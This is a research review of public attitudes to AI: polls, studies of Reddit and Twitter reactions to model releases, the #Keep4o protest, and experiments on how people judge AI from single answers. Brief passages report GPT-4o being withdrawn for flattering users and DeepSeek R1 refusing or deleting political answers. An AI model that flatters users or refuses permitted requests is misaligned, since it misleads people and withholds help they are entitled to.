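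People's reactions also depend on which harms they have in mind. Participants in the Clearer Thinking study rated 16 possible harms and worried most about misinformation, scams and control by authoritarian governments. They could believe they would spot a fake video and still fear living among people who don't. Psychologists call this the third-person effect, a tendency to think that harmful messages influence others more than oneself. Meanwhile, personal experience of AI is often pleasant. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30 per cent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, while only 5 per cent said chatbots hurt it.

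In Pew's interviews with about 5,100 workers, 71 per cent expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general and 40 per cent expected one on themselves. Economist George Ford thinks this gap will close as more people use AI. *Substance or Spectacle?* (Ford 2026), written for the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, reports that among workers who expected a major impact in general, 59 per cent of heavy AI users also expected one on themselves, against 49 per cent of lighter users. Among workers who did not expect a major impact in general, heavy use made no difference. Ford argues that people who have used AI can picture what it would do to their own work, and that the remaining workers will come to the same view in time.

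The conclusion is much weaker because the interviews took place on 12–18 December 2022, barely two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ford classed 35 per cent of the workers as heavy users because they reported using AI several times a day or more. Even in February 2026, only 24 per cent of American adults used chatbots daily. Most of the heavy users of 2022 must therefore have had other kinds of AI in mind, such as film recommendations or phone voice assistants, and were in no position to judge whether a language model could do their job.

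The questions were also about a major impact, which could be a good one, but Ford treats the answers as concern. In Ford's analysis, workers under 30 were the most likely to expect a major impact on themselves, about 10 points ahead of those aged 50 to 64. But in the same week of interviews, Pew found that adults under 30 were the least worried age group: 29 per cent were more concerned than excited. Many young workers in 2022 apparently expected AI to change their working lives and were not particularly afraid of it.

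### Old and free versions

Some people who work with the newest AI systems think that those who are unimpressed have only used worse ones. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, published an essay called "Something Big Is Happening", which spread widely online. He compared the moment to February 2020, when few people had grasped what Covid was about to do, and wrote that AI could now do the technical part of his own job. He argued that people who had tried a free chatbot and were unimpressed were judging AI by a product more than a year behind what paying customers had.

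Andrej Karpathy, who helped lead AI work at OpenAI and Tesla, made a similar argument in April. Axios' *The three realities of AI* quotes his post about "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". He says many people have formed their opinion of AI from one try at the free version of ChatGPT, while he spends 16 hours a day giving instructions to groups of AI agents. Axios divides people into three camps: "power users", who run agents around the clock; "doubters", who still think of AI as glitchy chatbots and viral failures; and "resisters", who understand AI and want no part of it.

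Karpathy is right that people's experience of AI varies enormously. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, from summer 2026, reports that about 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users paid for it, roughly one in 18. The most common use of chatbots among American adults is searching for information, and only 4 per cent say they use one almost constantly. Somebody who asks a chatbot for recipes and gives up after it makes a mistake won't learn how an agent performs on a day's programming. Practice seems to matter as well as paying. A March report from Anthropic, which sells AI systems, found that experienced users attempted harder tasks and succeeded more often.

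It is much less clear that different versions of AI explain people's different reactions. AI users are less negative than non-users. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 62 per cent of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected negative effects on society, and only 4 per cent expected mostly positive ones. Among all adults, 47 per cent expected negative effects. But people who like AI are more likely to start using it, so only an experiment that randomly assigns people to use a chatbot can show how much use changes their minds.

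The non-users' answers also don't fit very well with the theory that they are doubters. People who think AI is a toy have little reason to expect it to damage society, though there are exceptions, such as a teacher who thinks chatbots are useless but fears that schools will rely on them anyway. Most non-users seem to be alarmed, whereas we would expect doubters to be indifferent.

Differences in alarm between groups don't match differences in AI use either. People under 30 use AI more than older people do but expect more harm from it. Women have nearly caught up with men in using chatbots but remain more wary. The Quinnipiac University Poll reported in March 2026 that Americans' use of AI was increasing while their views of it soured. In the Clearer Thinking study, people's ratings of their own AI knowledge did not predict how worried they were, although only ten people in the sample called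 themselves experts.

The power users are also too few to account for the national split. If 3 per cent of American adults regularly ran AI agents and all of them were more excited than concerned, removing them from Pew's June 2026 figures would leave the public about as divided as before: 54 per cent of the remaining adults would be more concerned, 38 per cent equally concerned and excited, and 6 per cent more excited. The difference in versions may matter more in arguments among programmers, since power users and doubters could easily work in the same office.

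Ordinary polls provide little information about power users. Pollsters usually sort people by how often they use AI, and sometimes by brand, but rarely by whether they use the best version. Even if they did, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the public would supply only about 51 of the 5,119 people in Pew's February survey, and a percentage based on 51 people has a margin of error of about 14 points. A survey of paying subscribers would be far more informative, though it would miss people who had tried the best version and cancelled.

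The more serious objection to Karpathy and Shumer is that some heavy users are among the most alarmed. Shumer's essay was itself a warning. Axios reports that a growing number of workers with technical skills fear that AI will make them obsolete, and quotes a Meta engineer who wrote "I'm done with tech and I'm done with this unfair world". OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at his home in April. These individual cases can't show how common alarm is among heavy users, but they do show that seeing the best systems at work can frighten people as well as excite them.

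Better access would therefore probably reduce disagreement about what AI can do more than disagreement about whether to welcome it. A programmer who moves from a free chatbot to a good agent may come to agree with Karpathy about its abilities and, as a result, start to worry about her job.

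## What online communities say when a model is released

Polls come months apart and rarely capture the days after a release, when daily users of an AI system find out what has changed. Many of them write about it online. Their posts don't represent public opinion, because people choose whether to post, but they show what committed users praise and resent. Few of the posts are about where AI is heading. Users mostly want to know whether they can get the new system, whether it works and what happened to the old one.

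### Three years of posts on Reddit

Reddit hosts thousands of discussion forums, some about a single AI product. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covers 668,063 posts that opened discussions in 20 Reddit forums about AI systems between October 2022 and December 2025, excluding posts that were deleted or removed. More than two-thirds came from two forums about ChatGPT and OpenAI.

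Users refer to models in different ways, such as "GPT4", "ChatGPT4" or just "Claude", so the researchers first had to work out which system each post was about. They gave a language model a catalogue of 189 models from nine companies and told it to list only explicit mentions. It found about 505,000 in some 364,000 posts. One of the researchers then read 397 posts and listed the mentions independently, and the language model had matched 83 per cent of them exactly.

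A language model also sorted posts that named a single AI model into positive, neutral and negative, according to the writer's attitude to that AI model. It was instructed to treat news, questions and requests for help as neutral unless the writer clearly praised or criticised the AI model. Of these posts, 38 per cent were negative, 42 per cent neutral and 20 per cent positive. The sorting probably overstates both praise and criticism a little, because in a check on 150 posts, human readers labelled 82 neutral and the language model only about 65.

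To find out what people were writing about, the researchers split the posts into 365 batches and had a program suggest themes for each batch, such as "Pricing & Limits". Merging duplicates left 236 themes. The program marked which themes each post touched on, but it checked each post only against the themes from that post's batch. Some themes may therefore look new only because another batch had a different name for the same complaint.

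Finally, the researchers compared posts from before and after each of 35 releases. They used the 46 days on either side of the release date for OpenAI, and between 25 and 131 days for other companies, depending on how often each company released models. After 17 of the releases, the mix of positive, neutral and negative posts changed by more than chance would easily explain. That count may be too high, because the test treats every post as independent and the same people post repeatedly. The table shows the six releases that the researchers discuss most fully.

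| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Change in positive share (points) | Change in negative share (points) | Themes that grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,264 | 3,879 | −1.8 | +1.6 | Unmet expectations, access, price |
| GPT-5 | 7,588 | 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 | Worse performance, lost features |
| GPT-5.1 | 5,149 | 4,909 | +3.1 | −4.3 | Technical faults, refusals |
| Claude 4 | 1,058 | 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Coding and automation |
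| DeepSeek R1 | 119 | 2,253 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Missing features, comparison with rivals |
| Grok 3 | 331 | 1,839 | +4.2 | +8.0 | Missing features, unreliability |

### What users praised and resented

OpenAI presented GPT-4o in May 2024 with demonstrations in which the model held a spoken conversation and reacted to what a camera saw. The share of posts about a gap between what people expected and what they got then rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest rise for any theme in the study. These users had believed the demonstrations and judged the product by them, but they could not yet use the features they had seen. They asked when voice and video would arrive and which subscription they would need. Few were disappointed by the model's writing. The overall tone of posts hardly changed, and the small difference could be due to chance, possibly because the program counted questions such as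 "When do I get the new voice?" as neutral.

Claude 4 had the best reception of any release in the study. Anthropic released it in May 2025 and at the same time opened Claude Code, a coding agent, to the public after a limited preview. Programmers could use both in their work the same day. Of 100 posts from the themes that grew after the release, 64 mentioned Claude Code, compared with 13 of 100 from the themes that shrank. Even so, complaints about prices and usage limits rose by 3.1 points.

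Three months later, negative posts rose by 6.4 points after the release of Claude 4.1, but the model itself may have had little to do with it. Anthropic had announced weekly usage limits about two weeks before the release and introduced them about three weeks after it. A bug also made the model's answers worse for a few days at the end of August. Overlaps like these are a bigger problem for Google, whose 104-day windows can include several other product launches.

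Posts about DeepSeek's models increased 19-fold when the Chinese company released R1 in January 2025. Users admired the engineering and the low price, but demand was so high that many got only error messages. Some also objected that the model refused or deleted answers on political subjects. The share of negative posts rose 16 points, but the earlier posts came from a small group of early followers and the later ones from a crowd of newcomers, so the rise is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

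Grok 3 came from xAI, run by Elon Musk, who had promised a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. Praise and criticism both rose after its release, although the rise in praise could be due to chance. Musk came up repeatedly, in complaints about broken promises, in arguments over censorship and as a political figure. This is consistent with people judging an AI system partly by whether they trust its owner, but the posts can't confirm it because they don't show what each writer thought of Musk beforehand.

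After each of these six releases, none of the five fastest-growing themes was about jobs or the long-term dangers of AI. The closest was a theme about ethics and bias, which grew after GPT-5.1. The study's design partly explains this. People go to these forums for help with a product, and the instruction for finding themes focused on how people "perceive and use" language models. The study also kept only posts that named a company or model, so it would have left out a post that said "AI frightens me" without naming one. But users could still have discussed the future of AI when a stronger model came out, and in these forums other subjects grew faster.

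The negative posts therefore contain little of the alarm that polls measure. A programmer who is furious about a usage limit wants to use AI more, and may be very excited about it.

Better models did not make users steadily happier. Between late 2022 and late 2025, the negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27 to 46 per cent, although the models improved greatly. For Anthropic's models, it fell from 49 to 27 per cent between late 2023 and late 2025, while the positive share rose from about 20 to 35 per cent. Posts about Anthropic's models were more often negative in the Claude forums (37 per cent) than elsewhere (29 per cent), perhaps because daily users run into more faults. Loyal fans in those forums therefore don't explain the difference between the two companies.

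### The protest over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It described GPT-5 as its most advanced model, but many users experienced the change as a loss. They said the new model wrote worse, disrupted their routines and was colder. Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

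*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13 per cent described relying on it for work, including 6 per cent that did both. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business. Another, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". A third wrote "I don't care if your new model is smarter", so convincing that person of GPT-5's abilities would not have changed their view.

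Lai also investigated why private grief became public protest. Of the posts that complained of losing a choice, 28 per cent used the language of rights, compared with 15 per cent of the others. In the 31 posts with the strongest words, such as "forced", the share was 52 per cent. Lai suggests that people resist more when somebody openly takes a freedom away, which psychologists call reactance. The evidence for this is thin, because both measures come from word lists applied to the same posts, and someone who writes that a company "forced" a change on them is already close to claiming a right. Only an experiment that gave some users a choice and others none could show that losing the choice caused the protest.

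The protest lasted much longer than the first week. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts with the hashtag, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Activity rose again around later changes and peaked in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT after about two weeks' notice. Wu used a smaller version of GPT-4o to sort the posts. About 22,900 gave a reason for keeping the model, and some gave two. Of the 22,900, 37 per cent mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent the model's style or the quality of its replies, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equal replacement. Only 2 per cent of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about finding an alternative.

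Some of the qualities that GPT-4o's defenders loved worried its critics. OpenAI had withdrawn an update in April 2025 because it made the model flatter people, and the company listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. An OpenAI employee wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned", meaning that its behaviour did not match human interests well enough, and hoped that it would die soon. Both sides agreed that users could form a strong bond with the model, but they disagreed about whether that was good for users.

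The negative share on Reddit fell by 4.3 points after GPT-5.1 came out in November, less than half of its rise after GPT-5. Rahimzadeh and colleagues call this a partial recovery, and most of it came from fewer complaints about GPT-5 rather than from enthusiasm. The comparison period was also unusually bad. It began in late September, just as OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which one the user had picked.

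### ChatGPT's first months

Earlier studies found a much more positive mood. *ChatGPT* (Leiter, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 334,808 tweets with the hashtag #ChatGPT from the model's first ten weeks. About 30 per cent were positive, 52 per cent neutral and 18 per cent negative. The researchers also read 20 positive tweets from around the turn of the year, 14 of which expressed admiration for the model or its writing, such as its rap lyrics and answers to medical questions. Of 20 negative tweets from January, 13 expressed frustration with the model, mostly over its mistakes, and only a few writers worried about jobs.

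Leiter and colleagues also sorted the tweets by emotion. Joy accounted for 17.6 per cent and surprise for 9.8 per cent, while fear, anger, sadness and disgust together made up only 2.7 per cent. They read 20 of the tweets labelled as fear, and nine expressed fear of how capable ChatGPT was. Eight raised more specific worries, such as false information, job losses or unethical use, and seven of these came after the second or third update to the product. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some people moved from vague awe to particular concerns within weeks.

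Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023), in *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*, followed the same hashtag until June 2023 and found that the share of negative tweets fell from 22 per cent in December to 14 per cent. Tweets about education, marketing and healthcare were more positive, and those about cybersecurity, jobs and lawyers more negative. A month full of news about data leaks will therefore look more negative than a month full of marketing tips, even if nobody's opinion of ChatGPT has changed.

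On Reddit, people outside the product forums discussed larger questions. Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, searched for words such as "AI" and "ChatGPT" across 388 forums and gathered 33,912 comments. The most common topic was whether AI is conscious or intelligent, and jobs were also in the top ten. Comments on both topics were more often negative than positive, while comments on using AI for games or writing better prompts were more often positive. But the negative category included both fear of losing a job to AI and dismissal of the technology. One comment that Qi and colleagues give as an example of mistrust argues that GPT-4 only tosses words around and that AI is a marketing buzzword.

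Qi and colleagues found that members of technology forums used more positive and more negative emotional words than members of other forums, and concluded that technology forums are more polarised. The evidence is weak because the difference in positive words passes only a loose statistical test. They also counted r/Futurology, a forum about future technology, as non-technical.

When OpenAI announced its video generator Sora in February 2024, it published sample clips but did not release the system, so people discussed it without being able to try it. *Analysing the Public Discourse around OpenAI's Text-To-Video Model 'Sora' using Topic Modeling* (2024) took the 200 top-voted comments from each of ten Reddit discussions and used a program to group them into four topics by the words they contained. "Job" and "artist" were each among the leading words of two topics. One popular comment predicted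 that companies selling stock footage would "be on life support". The study did not measure tone, and the four topics share so many words that they are hard to tell apart. It also included a forum for visual-effects workers, who had an obvious reason to think about jobs. Still, it is plausible that people talk about the future of AI when they have only seen clips, and about faults and prices once they can use the product.

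### Who posts, and when

The tone of a discussion can change when new people join it, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 people post in December and 40 of them praise a chatbot. In January, the same 100 post again with the same views, and 100 newcomers join, of whom 20 praise it. The positive share falls from 40 to 30 per cent.

Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people's reactions to ChatGPT varied with the skills their jobs required. They collected 3.8 million tweets by 1.6 million users from the two months after its release, and used a language model to infer each user's occupation from their profile, which worked for about 494,000 people. They looked up how much writing, programming and mathematics each occupation requires. People in programming jobs joined the discussion earlier, and people in writing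 jobs joined later. For each extra point of writing skill that a job required, the odds of a positive tweet over a neutral one were about 10 per cent lower, and for each extra point of mathematics they were about 9 per cent higher.

On 10 December 2022, a user described making and publishing a children's book with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Writers, editors and art directors reacted angrily. This fits the idea that people's reactions depend on what they stand to gain or lose, since the user had made the book without people in their jobs. But they objected on grounds of ethics and artistic integrity as well as income, and those principles can be sincere even if they also protect a livelihood.

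Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that people who joined the discussion later were less positive on average, and concluded that these newcomers, rather than early enthusiasts changing their minds, had made the discussion less positive. Their evidence about the early enthusiasts is weaker, because their main analysis does not compare the same people's tweets over time. Their study also covers only two months, and in the longer period that Koonchanok and colleagues studied, negative tweets became rarer. Perhaps people who disliked ChatGPT said so once and lost interest, while those who used it daily kept posting.

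Reactions also differed by country. People in countries that score high on individualism, such as Sweden and Britain, joined the discussion earlier and were more often negative. A US survey, however, had found that individualistic people were more positive about AI, so a pattern across countries need not hold among people within one country.

Profession also influences what people discuss. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) found that detecting and punishing AI-written work accounted for 12 per cent of the material in education forums on Reddit, and that three-quarters of this came from teaching staff rather than students. On Twitter in early 2023, by contrast, education was one of the more positive subjects. A university lecturer who spends the weekend checking essays for machine-written passages has a very different experience of ChatGPT in education from a consultant who tweets tips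 for teachers.

### Why the studies disagree

The four studies that report an overall split fall into two groups.

| Study | Source and period | Positive (%) | Neutral (%) | Negative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiter and colleagues | Twitter, November 2022 to February 2023 | 30 | 52 | 18 |
| Rauchfleisch and colleagues | Twitter, November 2022 to February 2023 | 31 | 51 | 18 |
| Koonchanok and colleagues | Twitter, December 2022 to June 2023 | 35 | 46 | 19 |
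| Rahimzadeh and colleagues | Reddit, October 2022 to December 2025 | 20 | 42 | 38 |

The three Twitter studies agree closely, but they aren't fully independent. They cover many of the same tweets, and Leiter's and Koonchanok's teams used the same sorting program.

Timing explains part of the gap between Twitter and Reddit. In late 2022, 27 per cent of Reddit posts about OpenAI's models were negative, close to the 22 per cent that Koonchanok and colleagues found on Twitter that December. Most of the Reddit data comes from later years, when complaints were more common. But timing can't explain the whole gap, because the negative share fell on Twitter in the first half of 2023 but rose on Reddit over the long term.

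The two sites also attract different kinds of message. People use hashtags such as #ChatGPT to sell things, share news and show off results. Koonchanok and colleagues discarded about a third of their tweets as duplicates, automated posts and advertising, but some promotion surely got through. People who start discussions on a Reddit forum often have a problem to solve, and those whose chatbot works as expected have little reason to post.

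The programs also measured different things. Leiter and colleagues used one that judged the tone of a tweet, whereas Rahimzadeh and colleagues asked theirs for the writer's attitude to the AI system. A tweet praising a podcast about ChatGPT has a positive tone but expresses no view of ChatGPT. Of the 18 tweets that Leiter and colleagues confirmed as joyful, five were joyful about something other than ChatGPT. When they checked 40 tweets by hand, they found that the program had mislabelled nine, mostly by confusing neutral tweets with positive or negative ones. An error rate that high could easily hide the small week-to-week changes in tone that they report.

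How researchers collect posts can determine what they find. Someone who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to write #Keep4o, so studies of that hashtag can show why people protested but not how many users agreed with them. Wu's 6,270 accounts would be about one for every 140,000 of the more than 900 million people using ChatGPT weekly by 2026. Many more may have missed GPT-4o without posting, and many others may never have noticed the change.

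## Experiments on what people infer from one success or failure

People who post about a new model have often tried it only a few times and generalised from what happened. Experimenters can isolate this generalisation by showing people a single answer and asking what else they expect the system to get right. Their expectations depend heavily on how hard the task would have been for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested for human projection, the assumption that what is hard for people is hard for AI.

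### Which problems are hard, and for whom

Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks with clear right answers, so they used 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test, from fourth-grade to high-school level. Adults recruited online answered the problems, giving an average of about 41 answers each. A problem's difficulty was the percentage of people who got it wrong, which ranged from 0 to 92.

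They then gave each problem once to the version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5 in August 2023. It got 82 per cent right, compared with 67 per cent for people. But it failed about one problem in five at every level of difficulty, including problems that nearly every adult could solve. How hard people found a problem explained only 0.2 per cent of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

Other participants predicted these results. Of them, 911 estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving each of ten problems, and 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. They tried each problem themselves first and earned a small bonus for accurate estimates. On average, the 911 gave ChatGPT about a 90 per cent chance on the easiest problems and 65 per cent on the hardest, which was too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones.

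Their estimates for a random person fell about twice as steeply, from 85 to 30 per cent. This could mean that people only partly expect machines to find hard what humans find hard. Another reason, according to Dreyfuss and Raux, is that people think machines are better at mathematics in general, and difficulty matters less for a very able solver. As problems got harder, the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people lowered their estimates at almost the same rate as those judging ChatGPT.

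The researchers asked people to estimate ChatGPT's chance on a very hard problem, then let them revise the estimate after seeing how it had done on a different problem. The researchers estimated that a success on one of the problems hardest for people raised expectations by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest, and that a failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

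### Awe and dismissal from the same system

Dreyfuss and Raux explain these reactions with a model in which the observer places solvers on a single scale of ability and problems on a single scale of difficulty. Failing an easy problem suggests low ability because almost any solver manages it, and solving a hard one suggests high ability because few do. This reasoning works well for judging schoolchildren, and school tests rely on it.

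Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system solves 80 per cent of problems, whether they are easy or hard for people. Tessa and Karim have never used it and think it is equally likely to perform like a strong or a weak human solver. A strong solver gets 98 per cent of easy problems and 70 per cent of hard ones, and a weak solver gets 60 and 10 per cent. Averaging the two, they expect the system to solve 79 per cent of easy problems, which is almost exactly right, and 40 per cent of hard ones, which is half the true rate.

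Tessa then sees the system solve a hard problem. A strong solver is seven times as likely to do this as a weak one, so she now thinks there is a 7 in 8 chance (87.5 per cent) that the system is strong. Her estimate for easy problems becomes 0.875 × 98 + 0.125 × 60, or about 93 per cent, which is far too high. Karim sees it fail an easy problem. A weak solver is 20 times as likely to do that (40 per cent against 2), so he is almost sure that the system is weak, and his estimates fall to 62 per cent for easy problems and 13 per cent for hard ones.

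| What the observer has seen | Estimate for easy problems (%) | Estimate for hard problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 79 | 40 |
| One hard problem solved (Tessa) | 93 | 63 |
| One easy problem failed (Karim) | 62 | 13 |
| Both | 70 | 26 |
| The system's real success rate | 80 | 80 |

Tessa may well tell her friends that the machine can do anything, while Karim tells his that it can't even do sums. Yet the system behaved normally in both cases. Seeing both results wouldn't correct their views, because the silly mistake would lower their estimates of its ability by more than the impressive success raised them.

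In real life, the results people see are not random, because fans of a system share its successes on the hardest tasks and sceptics share its silliest mistakes, such as ChatGPT miscounting the r's in "strawberry". In *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), an interview published by MIT IDE, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Raux says that projection makes people "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes". Projection can therefore explain why one person is impressed and another is not, but it can't predict whether an impressed person will be excited or alarmed.

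The example also goes a little beyond the experiment, which did not directly test whether success on a hard task makes people overconfident about easy ones. Estimates for easy problems were already close to 100 per cent, so Dreyfuss and Raux asked people to revise only an estimate for a hard problem.

### Morgan and the black box

Their second experiment came closer to testing this, because participants had to decide which work to give to an AI. People solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both kinds. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or to the AI and saw whether each choice succeeded. They then made a final choice for ten more problems of each kind.

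The best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, for an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 if the AI did everything. But someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI will never settle on this split. Once they see the AI beat people on hard problems, they conclude that it must also be better at the easy ones.

The researchers introduced the AI to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. They introduced the same AI to 58 others as a "black box", with no wording that suggested a person. At the end, 34 per cent of the Morgan group gave all the work to the AI, compared with 15 per cent of the black-box group. Fewer of the Morgan group chose the best plan (55 per cent, compared with 73 per cent).

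These groups are small, and they come from a second run of the experiment. In the first run, with 309 people, the black-box description also reduced the share who gave everything to the AI, but it did not make the best plan more common. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so in the second run they labelled the two kinds of problem "grade school" and "high school". The black-box description also lowered people's expectations of the AI from the start, although this did not explain the whole difference.

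### Advice for parents

For a test outside mathematics, Dreyfuss and Raux used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so its advice is sound but sometimes doesn't address the question asked. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install one, or which baby food is best. Both answers are useless, but a person might plausibly make the first mistake.

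The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges. In each pair, users asked the same thing and got equally useless answers, but one answer showed a much stranger misunderstanding than the other. The researchers measured strangeness by asking parents how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question that way. Then they showed 905 parents and expectant parents three helpful exchanges followed by two useless ones. About half saw understandable mistakes and the rest saw strange ones.

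Strange mistakes lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80 per cent more than understandable mistakes did, and their trust by 75 per cent more. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen strange mistakes, 39 per cent chose the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 per cent of the first group and 3.3 per cent of the second used it. Those percentages represent only about six and 15 people, so the result for actual use is much less certain than the result for trust.

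Dewey picks from stored answers instead of writing new ones, so it is at best a stand-in for generative AI. But people who use a chatbot rarely know how it works, and Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias for that reason. Users with little information can reasonably start from what they know about other people, but this misleads them when the system's pattern of mistakes is unlike a person's.

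### From one answer to other subjects

People do not assume that a model's success or failure on one task predicts how it will do on every other. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, drew on 16,347 questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, literature and logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. When the researchers paired questions at random, most people kept their original estimate, since a model's knowledge of a television sitcom, for example, tells them little about its arithmetic.

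The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs of questions where the first answer was likely to matter, and collected 18,972 examples in all. The program learned to predict when people would revise their estimates, and put the average chance of a revision at 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a simple question about colour was unlikely to affect expectations about a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer was much more likely to. Human projection would predict this, since success on an easy question is weak evidence of ability, while failure seems to be strong evidence against it.

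A more capable model can give people worse results if its abilities form an unfamiliar pattern. In an example from Vafa and his co-authors, two models both do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. People use the first model only for arithmetic and always get correct answers. They see the second solve advanced problems and trust it with all their mathematics. If they divide their questions equally among the three subjects, a third of the answers will be wrong.

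Vafa and colleagues looked for such mismatches by comparing the program's predictions of people's expectations with the answers of eight language models. GPT-4 matched expectations best for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more than 50 per cent likely to be right, but worst for users who demanded 99 per cent. The gap at 99 per cent was tiny, though, with scores of 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model on a scale from 0 to 1. The expectations were also only predictions of what people would infer from a single answer. In one case, Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly answered a question about David Hume's moral philosophy but could not tell which was clearly wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a child's games for skipping school.

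### Whether the results still hold

These experiments used models that are now obsolete. A current model would probably solve nearly all of Dreyfuss and Raux's school problems, so people who expect it to do well on the easy ones would now be right. The mismatch now appears in other tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) contrasts AI agents' rapid progress on software tasks with robots' 12 per cent success rate on real household tasks, many of which people find easy. But projection is a habit of the people judging AI, so it could outlast any particular model, or fade as they get used to AI.

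A later experiment only partly supports it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. Participants saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They could then bid to use the tool on further diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success, so a higher bid meant more confidence in the tool.

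More errors lowered the bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25 cents, a gap that could easily be chance. In a questionnaire, however, errors on easy diagrams lowered people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than errors on hard ones did. Projection may therefore affect what people think of a tool without much affecting whether they use it. In the parenting study, by contrast, strange mistakes put people off the chatbot itself.

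The design may explain part of the difference. The ten diagrams appeared in rough order of difficulty, so participants could easily see where the tool failed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a pattern of ability unlike a human's if it is clear, just as people trust a calculator even though it cannot hold a conversation. Participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. That comparison was exploratory, but it fits the idea that people who know less about AI are more likely to judge it by what humans find difficult.

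### Describing AI in human terms

If people judge AI by human standards, describing it as if it were human might strengthen that tendency. The ELIZA effect, in which people read understanding into a program's words, comes from using a program, but a description can reach people who have never used one. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested the effect of descriptions with three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines, another as tools and the third as potential companions.

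In November 2024, they assigned 470 US adults to watch one of the videos or none, then asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Their ratings were higher for thinking and emotion, but not for bodily states such as tiredness. Their average for emotional capacities was still only 2.15, though, so probably few of them came to believe that chatbots have feelings.

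Trust in the models' answers was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31), so a more human image did not make people trust the models more. People who had seen the machine video felt more positive about language models than those who had seen no video (4.98 against 4.48). Knowing how a system works may make people feel more positive about it, but any friendly explanation could have had the same effect.

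Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 people, and the companion video had a similar effect on ten of the capacities. Across all groups, ratings of capacities such as reasoning and knowledge had fallen from 5.58 to 5.22 since the first study, even though the models had improved. Participants also answered factual questions with the help of an invented chatbot called Theta. They agreed with Theta about 75 per cent of the time whichever video they had seen, but those who had seen the machine video were less likely to agree when Theta contradicted itself.

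Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, edited three articles on language models and three on recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films, into human-like and neutral versions that differed only in wording. For example, the human-like version used the phrase "think and make the decisions they do" where the neutral version used "the mechanisms behind them". Between January and May 2026, participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of this material. The analysis covers 718 participants.

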